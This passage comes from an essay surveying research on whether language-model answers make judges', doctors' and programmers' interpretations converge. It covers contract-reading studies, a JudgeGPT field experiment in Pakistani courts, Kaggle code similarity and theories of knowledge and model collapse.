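Arbel and Hoffman point out that 59.8 per cent is still better than any human group did. The results aren't directly comparable, because the people read three contracts and never saw the 119.

All six models failed on the same five contracts, each of which contained a clause that reversed a norm. On two of them, all six chose the same wrong answer. If each model had an independent 40 per cent chance of error on each of the 22 unusual clauses, we would expect all six to miss about 0.1 clauses, far fewer than five. Some clauses were surely harder than others, which would raise the expected number, but without human answers we cannot tell by how much.

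One of the five was a licence that, unlike most, let the holder pass its rights on to anyone without the owner's consent. Suppose a distributor paid extra for this freedom, but the clause was left out of the final draft by mistake, and the owner now objects to a sublicence. A judge who consulted any of the six models would probably get the answer that the parties likely meant to require consent. If the judge followed that answer, the distributor would lose a right it had paid for.

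A model can miss an unusual meaning even when it reads carefully. Suppose that 90 of every 100 such licences require consent and that the rest of the document gives no clue. The most accurate policy is to predict consent every time, which is right in 90 disputes and wrong in the ten where the parties wanted something else. The models did better than this on unusual clauses because the surrounding text usually contained clues. But where the clues are faint, a model that favours the common reading will be accurate on average and still get the exceptions wrong.

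Experience has the same effect on lawyers. In the third of the original contracts, a tea company agreed to buy its bottles from one manufacturer, and the hidden clause required the company to pay for bottles made on the basis of a forecast. Lawyers did worse on this contract than the public did. Most of those who got it wrong assumed that only a signed purchase order could bind the buyer, which Arbel and Hoffman think is probably the industry's normal rule.

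People did far better than models on the follow-up question about the price the manufacturer could charge. In 84 runs, a model had correctly answered that the tea company must pay. The models then chose the wrong price in all 84, and in 81 they chose the same one, the list price in the contract's first section. This mistake was about a prominent number, not market custom, and it is the clearest case in these studies of models sharing a misreading that many people avoided.

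### Unstable answers with a common lean

Other experiments have found leanings that are more political. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave US federal judges the file of an appeal and varied both the defendant and the precedent. According to Arbel and Hoffman, changing the defendant, which was legally irrelevant, shifted the share of judges upholding the decision by 45 percentage points, while a weak precedent had no detectable effect. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and found it more formalist than the judges, meaning it followed rules and precedent more closely.

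Many people would prefer the model's approach, since the judges also had a shared leaning, towards something the law told them to ignore. But if courts relied on a formalist model, they would lose some of the pressure that judges put on harsh rules by resisting them in sympathetic cases. Posner and Saran tested only one model, so their result doesn't show whether other companies' models are formalist too.

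The lean towards prosecution in the 140,000 memos that the Slaw column mentions also comes from a single company's chatbot. Strikingly, prompts for the defence did not remove it, although a few casual words reversed the balance of answers in the trampoline experiments. But the lean would count as convergence only if it were stronger than the one lawyers show when they read the same files.

A model's individual answers can be unstable even if its answers lean one way on average. Suppose that 100 judges would divide 60 to 40 on whether a claim is covered. Each asks a model in their own words, and 80 of the wordings produce "covered". The model is unreliable, since any of those judges might have got the opposite answer by rephrasing. But if all the judges follow the answers they get, the division goes from 60–40 to 80–20. If the wordings had instead produced an even split, the same unreliable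 model would have left the judges more divided than before.

Choi's disputes seem to include both situations. Where 3 per cent of paraphrases change GPT-4.1's verdict, two judges who phrase the question independently will get the same verdict about 94 per cent of the time. Where 40 per cent change it, the figure is about 52 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. All five disputes came from real litigation, so even among contested questions a model may answer some almost uniformly and give varied answers to others.

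But judges don't phrase their questions independently. "Ordinary meaning" is the legal test, and Newsom published his exact question for others to copy. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, his formal wording produced more yes than no answers, while the casual wording produced about six times as many no answers as yes. Lawyers and judges who use the same wording could therefore get answers that lean the same way, even from a model whose answers change with every rewording. Opposing lawyers have good reason to word the question differently, which would reduce this effect, but a judge working alone has no such reason.

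Newer models may also be more consistent. The sharpest reversals come from GPT-3.5, Claude 3 and small open models, which are now several generations old. In another part of their study, Arbel and Hoffman asked more recent models about each of 145 contracts twice, once whether the first party should win and once whether the second should. The two answers were consistent about 85 per cent of the time. So two lawyers on opposite sides of the same contract would usually get the same prediction, whichever had the better case.

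## How a model's answer changes professional work

A judge who asks a model about the farmer's late complaint may adopt its answer, reject it, or keep only its phrasing. Similar answers from models will make professionals' work more alike only if professionals adopt the substance of those answers. Studies of writers, judges and programmers suggest that people adopt some parts of an answer much more readily than others.

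### Anchoring on a first answer

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, even after thinking it over. Suppose five judges would allow a buyer two, four, six, eight and ten weeks to complain about seed. All five read a model's answer that five weeks is usual, and each moves a quarter of the way towards that figure. Their limits are now 2.75, 4.25, 5.75, 7.25 and 8.75 weeks, so the range has shrunk from eight weeks to six. A farmer who complained after exactly six weeks would have won before three of the five judges and now wins before two. The majority would now rule against the farmer, although the judges still disagree and none has adopted the model's figure.

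Anchoring makes people's judgments converge only if they see similar answers. If the model's answer had matched whatever limit each judge tentatively suggested, as answers tended to do in Parikh's tests, none of the five would have changed theirs.

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, tested the effect with fiction. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote unaided, another could ask GPT-4 for a three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five ideas. Another 600 people then rated the stories, at first without knowing that some writers had used AI. The third group's stories scored 8.1 per cent higher than the unaided ones for novelty and 9.0 per cent higher for usefulness, meaning roughly how publishable they were. Writers who had done worst on a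 separate creativity test gained the most.

The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100 based on embeddings, access to one idea raised a story's similarity to the rest of its group by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Each increase is about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores among the unaided stories. Offering five ideas instead of one did little to restore variety, perhaps because the writers requested only 2.55 on average and all the ideas came from one model.

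Doshi and Hauser also compared each story with an AI idea on the same topic. Stories by writers with access to AI were about 5 per cent more similar to the idea the writer had seen than unaided stories were to a randomly chosen idea. The topic was the same in both comparisons, so it can't explain the difference, which is probably due to anchoring.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, a review of research on creative thinking, describes an experiment in which an AI partner made people more creative on simple tasks but less creative on complex ones, where they became fixated on its suggestions. According to the review, the evidence does not establish that a single anchoring mechanism causes all these effects.

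### Editing instead of writing

People who start from a finished draft may leave most of it alone. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,501 British adults gave their views on three political propositions each. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph for them, working from their rating of the proposition, from bullet points, or from a paragraph they had already written. The researchers told participants to edit the result until it reflected their opinion.

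The writers edited only 23 per cent of the paragraphs, and most of their edits were minor. The editing rate was below 30 per cent for every type of input, even when a model had only a rating and had to come up with the reasons itself. The writers weren't indifferent to the issues, as their median confidence in their opinions was 74 out of 100.

A writer who leaves a model's paragraph unedited may agree with it, but people can agree with an argument they would never have made. A woman who supports a cap on rents because her rent doubled might accept a paragraph about teachers leaving the city. Her position would be unchanged, but her own reason would be missing from the debate. If a judge accepted a model's draft judgment in the same way, the judgment would give the model's reasons for the judge's decision. Judges have more cause to edit than survey volunteers, because they sign the result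 and the losing party may appeal.

### Alternatives that never come up

*Reactive Writers* (2026) studied people writing with an assistant that suggested how to continue their text and favoured one side of the issue. The writers accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas the assistant offered. They could therefore choose sincerely each time, even though the assistant's suggestions were slanted.

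A doctor could be in the same position with the 85-year-old who once had a stomach bleed. Suppose a model sets out the case for and against a blood thinner, and the doctor decides against it. For some patients there is a third option, an implant that closes off the part of the heart where most of the dangerous clots form. If the model doesn't mention the implant, the doctor may not think of it, however carefully they weigh the other two options.

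An earlier experiment with random assignment establishes cause and effect, which *Reactive Writers* does not. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people replied to a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, while others received suggestions from a model set up to argue for one side. The suggestions affected the participants' own views.

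The model in that experiment had a deliberate and consistent slant. Ordinary models' leanings on legal questions, such as a tendency towards the usual contract term, are less blatant. They may have less influence as a result, but users also have less reason to notice and resist them.

### The size and direction of the effect

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies of people doing creative work with AI. They found a small but statistically significant loss of variety in meaning, which publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results, did not explain. A shorter conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the effect at 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random piece of AI-assisted work would be more typical than a random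 piece of unaided work about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if AI had no effect. That leaves a great deal of variety, but the same small push on every member of a profession could still matter.

The loss of variety was greater when the task limited which ideas were relevant than when people could answer almost anything. Legal interpretation is limited in this way, since a judge has to work with the words of the statute and the facts of the case. This is only a weak reason to expect a larger effect in law, because the constrained tasks in the analysis were still creative. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that the loss may persist after people stop using the AI.

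When people's writing becomes more alike, one group may move further towards the other's style. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) compared 118 Indian and American participants who wrote about cultural practices with or without autocomplete. The suggestions moved the Indians' writing towards Western styles. They also saved the Americans more work, and the Indians had to put in more effort to get similar benefits.

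A lawyer in a small jurisdiction may face a similar pull if most of the legal writing in a model's training data comes from larger ones. However, the experiment measured writing style, and a lawyer in Nairobi can adopt American phrasing without adopting American law.

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan's trial courts

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, report a field experiment on the ordinary work of 1,559 trial judges from 118 district courts, about half of Pakistan's trial judiciary. The researchers and Pakistan's Federal Judicial Academy built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. For each question, it searches about 128,000 judicial opinions and 943 statutes by keyword and gives the model the ten best-matching passages. Two judges who ask about the same point in similar terms will therefore tend to get answers based on the same passages, as well as from the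 same model.

The researchers randomly assigned the judges to three groups:

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in judicial work |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general |

The first group is so large because the academy wanted more judges to have both the tool and the training. Their course was six 90-minute evening lectures, with exercises in research, summarising and drafting, and repeated advice to check the chatbot's sources.

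Access alone did not lead to much use. Judges with targeted training logged in about 56 times on average and sent about 212 prompts, while those with generic training logged in about 10 times and sent 25 prompts. Use also fell over time, from 692 active JudgeGPT users in March 2025 to 234 in May 2026.

Judges in the control group could still use ChatGPT and similar tools. In a survey about three months after the courses, 55 per cent of them said they used generative AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. Targeted training with JudgeGPT raised this share by about 13 percentage points. The experiment therefore compares judges who use more AI with judges who use less, which would make any effect on uniformity harder to detect.

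Districts with more trained judges resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, where about a fifth of a district's judges had JudgeGPT and the targeted course, the researchers estimate 1,848 extra cases a year, 6.3 per cent of the average district's total. This estimate is less reliable than the figures on use because it compares districts instead of individual judges and covers only one year after the training. The paper's summary statistics also list a maximum of 48 for the share of trained judges, which cannot exceed one, so the table or the underlying data may contain an error.

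Litigants did not appeal more often. The average was about 19 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases. Greater exposure to JudgeGPT lowered the rate by less than 1 per cent, and this change was not statistically significant under the strictest corrections. It will take years to learn how many of the decisions higher courts reverse.

The researchers collected about 4,000 judgments that participants had written before and after the courses and submitted as coursework. Detection software attributed about 15 per cent of the control group's text to AI, and the share was about 8.5 percentage points higher for judges with targeted training. Length and readability hardly changed. Trained judges cited about three fewer statutes and precedents per judgment, against an average of about seven, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

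The researchers also had GPT-5-mini compare earlier and later judgments by the same judge, without labels showing which came first. It preferred the later one in about 59 per cent of comparisons for trained judges and 42 per cent for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers who assessed a sample agreed with the model about 71 per cent of the time, and with each other 73 per cent. This supports the measure reasonably well, but the results come from at most 259 judges, and the statistical evidence for better writing is weak. Automated evaluators in Kim and colleagues' study preferred essays with common arguments, so a model that grades judgments may also count conformity as quality.

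### What the experiment did not measure

Mehmood and colleagues do not report any measure of similarity between judges, whether in wording, citations or outcomes. Their registered plan included "argument diversity" among the features of judgments they would analyse, but for that part of the plan they report only a readability score and a citation count. The count can't show convergence, because two judges who each cite seven authorities may cite the same seven or fourteen different ones.

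The appeal rate isn't conclusive either. If judges who used to split 60 to 40 on whether a complaint was late all began ruling that it was, the losing farmers might appeal no more often than losing parties did before.

The researchers already have much of what they need to check whether trained judges' citations overlap more after the course than before it, and whether the overlap grew less in the control group. The Slaw reader suggested a similar comparison for Canadian courts. Outcomes would be harder to compare because the judges decided different cases, and a rise in agreement might only mean that the cases had become more alike. For a cleaner test, the researchers could give every judge the same invented dispute and report how the judges divided as well as how many reached a sound result.

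### What judges delegated

JudgeGPT's chat logs record what judges handed over to the model, which is the step before convergence. The researchers used a language model to sort the prompts by what the judge seemed to want. In nearly 60 per cent, the judge asked for an explanation of law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already settled the substance and wanted JudgeGPT to carry out a task, such as correcting the grammar of an order.

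In another fifth of the prompts, judges supplied the facts and left JudgeGPT to propose the decision, work out the reasoning or write the opinion. One judge described a man who was suing his brother for a share in a business. The man said it had belonged to their late father, while the brother said he had founded it himself. The judge then asked, "what should be the fate of case?"

For the average judge in the logs, about 8 per cent of conversations included a request for help in deciding a particular case. Logs can capture requests that a judge might forget or prefer not to mention in a survey like the one of US federal judges.

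The logs do not record how often judges followed the advice. The researchers classified the prompts without looking at the answers, and did not trace the answers to judgments. But some requests for information may also have influenced how judges read the law. One judge asked whether a plaintiff must appear in person when filing a new family suit. The judge was looking up a rule if the law on that is clear, but asking for an interpretation if it is contested, even without mentioning a case.

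General legal questions like this made up about 40 per cent of the average judge's conversations. Targeted training reduced that share and increased the share of editing and summarising, so how judges learn to use the tool can change which parts of their work they give to it.

### Doctors who decide first

Some doctors say they limit a model's influence by forming their own view before they ask. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 doctors training as general practitioners in Germany, 15 of whom used AI at least several times a week. The doctors typically listed possible diagnoses themselves, then used a model to check or challenge the list. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded."

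Fourteen of the 17 doctors used AI as a source of ideas, including diagnoses they might have missed. Here the model adds options to a list the doctor has already made, which is the reverse of the problem with unseen alternatives. This can broaden each doctor's thinking, but the gain across a profession is smaller because doctors who consult the same model will tend to receive the same additions.

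Three of the trainees acknowledged that a model had strongly influenced them or come close to doing so. Seven thought that general practitioners were especially exposed to this influence, because they deal with a wide range of problems and often have no colleague at hand. Several pointed out that they could spot a wrong answer only if they already knew enough about the subject.

These accounts come from volunteers, and the researchers observed no consultations. A doctor may also fail to notice an anchor. In the example of the five judges, the judge whose limit moved from six weeks to 5.75 might well say that the model had only confirmed what she thought. If she had written down "six weeks" beforehand, she could at least see that her limit had changed.

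### What programmers keep for themselves

The strongest evidence against general convergence comes from programming. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) analysed 61,565 programs published for 285 contests on Kaggle, where competitors try to make the best predictions from the same data. The programs date from 2019 to mid-2026, covering the years before and after AI coding assistants arrived.

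The programs increasingly use the same random seed. Many of them involve chance, and programmers often set a seed number so that others can reproduce the results. Almost any number will do, but programmers have long favoured 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, about 42 per cent of the programs with a seed used that number. By May 2026 the share was 91.9 per cent.

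Burtch then measured similarity within each contest in two ways, leaving out the seeds. The first measure compared the literal code, and the second compared embeddings designed to represent what the code does. In a check on artificial programs, the first grouped programs by naming style and the second grouped them by method. In the real contests, the literal code became more alike after ChatGPT's release, but the approaches did not. The same was true among competitors who had been active before ChatGPT, so the change was not just due to newcomers who relied on AI.

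The convergence was greatest in variable names and routine steps such as loading data and drawing charts. It did not extend to the choice of machine-learning algorithm. Burtch suggests that competitors tell the assistant which algorithm they want but leave the routine details to it, so only the choices they delegate converge on the model's defaults. He also cites a 2026 trial in which ChatGPT polished students' solutions without narrowing the range of their ideas.

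This explanation fits the results, but the study did not test it because the prompts were not available. However, contests with more signs of AI use also had somewhat more similar approaches on one of the two measures of variety, although the association was only about half as strong as for the literal code. Kaggle also rewards people for finding a better method than everyone else, which gives them a reason to choose their method themselves.

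### Delegating an interpretation

If Burtch is right, the effect on legal interpretation depends on what the professional leaves to the model. A judge who has decided that six weeks was a reasonable time and asks for a clear paragraph saying so delegates only the wording, but one who asks whether six weeks was reasonable delegates the interpretation. Burtch warns that people may also leave the approach to a model when they think it knows better than they do. Doctors who use OpenEvidence for questions outside their specialty may often be in that position.

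Minor choices also matter more in law than in a Kaggle contest, where a seed of 42 rarely affects anyone else's program. A judge who keeps control of the outcome may still let a model choose which precedents to cite or how to phrase the legal test. When the US Supreme Court borrowed Nimmer's wording on fair use, it also adopted his ranking of the factors. Shared wording can therefore make the law more uniform, even when judges decide for themselves who should win.

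Most professionals also have less to gain from being different than a Kaggle competitor does. A trial judge who adopts an unusual reading mainly increases the risk of reversal, so the conventional answer is attractive even without a model to suggest it. Advocates have more reason to differ, because an unusual argument may win and opposing advocates have to disagree on at least one point.

The results from creative writing are a poor guide to the size of the effect on experts. The story writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment had no prior position to defend, no authorities to check, and nothing to lose by accepting an idea. Judges and doctors have training, sources and responsibility for the result, which should make them harder to sway. But variety matters less to them than to a novelist, and they may accept a conventional answer because it seems more likely to be right. The average judge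 in the Pakistani experiment decided about 115 cases a month, which leaves little time to form an independent view of each before reading the model's suggestion.

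## How a common reading can become entrenched

Suppose a seed company's lawyer reads in a language model's answer that six weeks is too late for a farmer to complain. The lawyer puts that reading in a brief, the judge adopts it, and the judgment goes into a legal database. Months later, another judge asks a research tool the same question. The tool retrieves the judgment, and the second judge, seeing that a real decision supports the model's answer, adopts the same reading. A third judge then finds two decisions that look like independent opinions, although both come from one model.

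Retrieval can complete this loop as soon as a database adds the judgment. Training takes longer, because a developer must first collect new briefs, judgments and articles and build the next model from them. Either way, the reading gains authority through repetition rather than through argument, much as treatises became law once courts cited them. Other judges can usually decline to follow a trial judge, but once an appeal court adopts the reading, lower courts have to apply it. Medicine has no binding precedent, but a reading can gain authority in a similar way as review articles and guidelines repeat it.

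### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose 30 per cent of the writing on a question supports a minority reading, and a language model produces that reading with probability m² / (m² + (1 − m)²), where m is the reading's current share of the writing. This formula exaggerates the majority, as preference tuning can. When m is 0.3, the probability is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16 per cent.

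Half of the next round of writing follows the model, and the other half comes from people who don't use it. In one version, these people mirror the current literature, so 30 per cent of them support the minority reading at first and fewer do later. In the other, they work from the primary sources, and the share supporting the minority reading stays at 30 per cent.

| Round | Other half mirrors the literature | Other half stays independent |
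|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 15% | 19% |
| 3 | 9% | 18% |
| Long run | 0% | 17% |

In the first version, the minority reading disappears even though half of the writers never consult the model, because those writers rely on literature that the model has already shaped. Readers who go back to the statute and the cases preserve the minority reading, but at little more than half its original share. If only a tenth of the writing draws independently on those sources and four tenths mirrors the literature, the share settles near 5 per cent.

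The decline depends on the model exaggerating the majority. If it presented each reading in proportion to its share, the shares would stay the same. The example also assumes that nobody appeals, that no reading gains support on its merits, and that each round replaces the last. The last assumption is the least realistic for law, because old judgments stay in the databases. If each round instead added a tenth to the existing literature, and the model gave all of it equal weight, the minority share in the first version would take ten rounds to fall to 23 per cent.

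Rogers' paradox describes a related problem in cultural evolution. Copying saves each person the effort of learning, but as copiers multiply, fewer people check whether the copied answer still works, and the group ends up no better off. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues in which people could also learn from an AI that tracked the population's average. The paradox persisted until people could override the AI by relearning after a copied answer failed. With contested questions, failure is rarely so clear, and a judge who misreads "reasonable time" may never find out unless a higher court says so.

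### Theories of knowledge collapse

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) simulates people choosing where to get their knowledge. It represents the truth as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people can pay for a sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI sample that leaves out the tails, or take no sample. The 100 most recent samples make up public knowledge. People earn more when their sample brings public knowledge closer to the truth, which gives them a reason to look for rare ideas as those ideas become scarce in public knowledge.

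That reward was not always enough. Peterson measured the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. After nine generations it was 0.09 if AI was no cheaper than the alternative, 0.22 if it was 20 per cent cheaper, and 0.40 if it was half the price. These figures assume the AI omits everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the average, or over two fifths of the curve. When it omitted only ideas more than two standard deviations away, the effect was minimal.

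Knowledge kept narrowing only if each new generation assumed that existing public knowledge was the whole field. Without this generational turnover, the tails (the less common knowledge) thinned and then stabilised. The legal equivalent would be a young lawyer who has never seen anyone argue that six weeks was in time, and assumes that others tried the argument and lost. People who learned quickly which source was more valuable preserved more of the tails, even when AI was much cheaper.

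Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a different kind of damage, the loss of shared knowledge. People who work out their own problems also add a little to what everyone knows, and an AI agent that supplies a tailored answer removes their reason to do the work. A lawyer who reads two hundred decisions about late complaints may publish what she found, but she has no findings to publish if an agent gives her the answer. The MIT Stone Center's summary of the model, *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), says that society's stock of useful general knowledge could gradually disappear. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that this depends on how far people reduce their effort when AI helps them, which the paper does not measure. It also argues that the assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge is increasingly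 hard to defend.

### Training on model-written text

When models deteriorate because they learn from other models' output, computer scientists call it "model collapse". *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) explains one cause with a die. If you roll a fair die ten times without getting a two and then reweight it to match your rolls, it will never show a two again. Similarly, if only 2 per cent of articles support a reading, a random sample of 100 articles has about a 13 per cent chance of missing it. A model that learned only from a sample without that reading could not pass it on.

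*AI Cannibalism and the Law* (Cyphert, Perl and Tu, 2024) reviews the early experiments for lawyers. In one, image models degraded within a few generations when trained only on synthetic images, or on synthetic images plus a fixed set of real ones. A supply of fresh real images could delay the collapse for much longer.

Critics reply that the most alarming results come from experiments that unrealistically delete all existing data after each generation, whereas on the internet new synthetic text joins the old human text (*Position*, 2025). *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) proves that for simple linear models the error stays below a fixed limit if data accumulate, but keeps growing if new data replace the old. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) finds that collapse is avoidable under standard assumptions even as the share of real data approaches zero. It also constructs artificial cases,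 outside those assumptions, in which collapse happens arbitrarily quickly.

Case law accumulates, so the replies fit it better than the original experiments do. But the replies mostly concern average error, which can stay low while a rare reading disappears. *Context Collapse* (2026) repeats a list of eight definitions of model collapse, and only one, the loss of rare "tail" data, describes what would happen to a minority reading. Wright and colleagues found rising variety in models' claims, so there is little sign of a general narrowing so far.

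### Retrieving model-written text

Druck and Smith, who work at the marketing firm Graphite, tested the faster route. They gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic questions such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" with real web pages as sources. They turned some of the answers into articles, added these to the sources, and asked again over many rounds. They counted a question that asked for a list as collapsed when all ten answers in a round named the same people or products, and any other question as collapsed when all the pairs of answers they checked were paraphrases.

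By the end, 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6 per cent) had collapsed. In the most realistic design, the model's articles competed with the original pages in a search, and collapse rates still ranged from 74 to 83 per cent. One article was often enough to start a collapse, because the models cited their own articles disproportionately often, even after the researchers controlled for quality. No simulation collapsed without such articles.

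Luck partly determined which answer survived. When the researchers ran the streamer question nine times, different names survived each time. In another simulation, about the best video games, every first-round answer named *Half-Life*, but by the tenth round none did. If legal research worked like this, a reading could become standard without being the best, or even the most common at first.

Legal research differs from these simulations in several ways. The simulations added no new human writing, while courts receive briefs from opposing sides every day. Each model also retrieved only its own articles, and the questions were mainly about consumer choices, for which no source has the authority of a supreme court. Outside the simulations, the loop has at least begun for questions about consumer choices. A detection program classified 42.7 per cent of the pages that ChatGPT cited in June 2026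 as wholly or partly AI-generated, up from 38.9 per cent in January.

### Has AI narrowed science?

The largest body of evidence on whether AI narrows a field comes from science, but the best-known study is mostly about AI other than language models. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They identified about 311,000 that used AI, most often older machine-learning methods for classifying data or images.

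Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, but their papers covered less ground as a group. Measured with embeddings, samples of AI papers spread 4.63 per cent less from their centre than samples of non-AI papers. Papers citing the same AI paper were 22 per cent less likely to engage with one another than those citing the same non-AI paper.

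Hao and colleagues think AI papers have a narrower spread than other papers mainly because AI research gathers where data are plentiful. That explanation hardly applies to a judge asking what "reasonable time" means. AI papers also made up only 0.75 per cent of the total, so their narrower spread does not show that science as a whole contracted. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully establish cause and effect.

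Studies of language models have found the opposite, or little change. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints, including many in law and the social sciences. After authors showed signs of using language models, they were 11.9 per cent more likely to cite books, and they cited slightly newer and less famous work. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, followed 775,323 scientists, mainly in biomedicine. The average number of fields in which each published rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025, faster than expected from the earlier trend. Neither study proves that language models caused these changes, and the scientists in the second study who used AI most in their writing already worked more broadly before 2023.

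Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, compared the full texts of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The variety of topics barely changed in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but the decline began long before ChatGPT, as researchers turned to deep learning. Biomedicine seemed to narrow sharply after 2022, but most of the drop disappeared when the team removed 105 stock terms used in statements about licences, contributors and similar matters.

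These studies measure which topics scientists choose and what they cite, so they can't show whether scientists agree more about any given question. Doctors could publish on more diseases than ever while all reading the evidence on blood thinners the same way. The results do weaken the broader prediction that language models will quickly narrow everything researchers in a field look at.

### The legal version of the argument

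Cyphert and colleagues expected lawyers' reliance on AI to slow the development of law. Appellate lawyers often ask courts to change a rule, but a model trained on existing law may offer them fewer new arguments, especially if much of its training text came from other models.

In *The Dead Law Theory*, Catanzaro makes a more sweeping argument against originalism, the theory that a legal text keeps the meaning it had when lawmakers adopted it. He argues that if meaning is a fact about historical usage, originalists have no principled reason to reject a machine that measures usage. But he adds that AI-generated text is saturating the data future models learn from, and that the resulting decay "eliminates marginal claims first", including those on which life and liberty depend. He also thinks that models manipulate symbols without grasping meaning, so using them to interpret law is a category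 error that better technology won't fix.

The saturation argument is weakest against originalism, the theory he attacks. An originalist who wants to know what a phrase meant in 1791 can search a collection of eighteenth-century texts, and its curators can keep out new AI prose by checking dates. A general chatbot is more exposed, but its developer can keep the old texts in the training data and add to them. The claim that marginal readings will be lost is plausible, since rare material is easiest to lose, but not every marginal reading protects liberty, and some are marginal because courts examined them and found them wrong.

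The category error has no bearing on entrenchment, because a model could give courts uniform or varied answers whether or not it understood law. *Generative Misinterpretation* makes the more limited claim that models are not currently fit to interpret law. It adds that people accept judges' opinions because judges are supposed to reason from the sources to a conclusion, whereas a model can produce persuasive legal prose without doing so. In the loop, later courts would defer to such prose as if a judge had done the reasoning.

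### What can dislodge a reading

New facts can reopen a question. If a cheap test could show within days whether seed will sprout, six weeks would seem much slower than it does now, and the old decisions would no longer fit. Losing parties also have a reason to keep arguing for the minority reading. A farmer with a ruined crop will pay a lawyer to argue that the usual answer is wrong, and that lawyer can ask a model for the opposing case. In Peterson's terms, the farmer stands to profit from rare knowledge. The common reading is more likely to become entrenched in small claims, because neither side may find original research worth paying for.

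Appeal courts can correct individual decisions. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* that a federal appeals court vacated an injunction in October 2026 and sent the case to another judge. The first judge's orders had cited invented parties and quotations and a case that did not exist. Anyone who looks for a nonexistent case can discover the mistake, but looking up citations won't reveal a questionable reading supported by real cases. Appeals can also be rare, as they were in the Pakistani courts.

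Legislators can replace an entrenched reading, for example by giving buyers of seed sixty days to complain. But they have to notice the problem first, and when every court shares a reading, few conflicts arise to draw attention to it. A lawyer can help expose the problem by limiting a search to decisions and treatises from before 2023, which show how courts divided when few, if any, judges used a chatbot. Those sources can be out of date on other points, but they come close to the independent half of the illustration.

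### Detecting convergence in case law

The reader who commented on the Slaw column reasoned that if models keep using the same arguments, they will probably keep citing the same authorities. Suppose that before 2023 courts divided their citations on late complaints among four precedents, in shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. Two citations picked at random would be to the same precedent 30 per cent of the time. If the shares are now 70, 20 and 10 per cent, and courts no longer cite the fourth precedent, that figure rises to 54 per cent.

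A rise like that could have innocent causes. A higher court may have settled the point, so a fair test would use questions that are still open. Citations may also have been concentrating for years, as topics had in computer science, so researchers should compare recent figures with the earlier trend, not just with a single year. Textual similarity can have innocent causes too. Judgments contain standard paragraphs about procedure and the burden of proof, and a new court template will make decisions look more alike, as the stock terms did in biomedicine.

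Neither measure tracks what judges decide. Where courts assign cases at random, researchers could compare how often each judge rules for the buyer. If the rates ranged from 40 to 80 per cent before 2023 and now range from 55 to 65 per cent, the judges' decisions have probably converged, whether or not their writing has become more similar.

No one seems to have published such a study of case law. Existing work mostly looks for AI use. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare* reports that researchers at MIT and the University of Southern California found AI-generated text in about one in five complaints filed in US federal courts. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) mentions an informal analysis of federal court opinions. Reynolds (2026), in *The Bench-to-Bar AI Convergence*, an article from a company that sells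 professional training, describes a study that found signs of AI drafting in more than 2,000 federal appeal decisions. Reynolds also says the opinions vary less in style and may rely on the same secondary sources, but gives no figures and doesn't name the study.

*Appealing to Large-Language-Model-as-Judge* (2026) presents a database that could provide a baseline. It covers all 440,000 published opinions of the US federal appeals courts from 1892 to 2025, including the judges, the issues and whether each outcome was liberal or conservative. A language model coded the opinions and agreed with human coders on the direction of the outcome about 80 per cent of the time, so a small change in how judges divide could be hard to separate from coding errors. The database also contains only three years of decisions made after ChatGPT's release.

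## When uniform readings help a field and when they harm it

If researchers found that judges' decisions had converged, they would still have to work out whether the courts were worse off. Courts have good reasons to want some uniformity, and much of the disagreement among experts helps no one.

### The case for consistency

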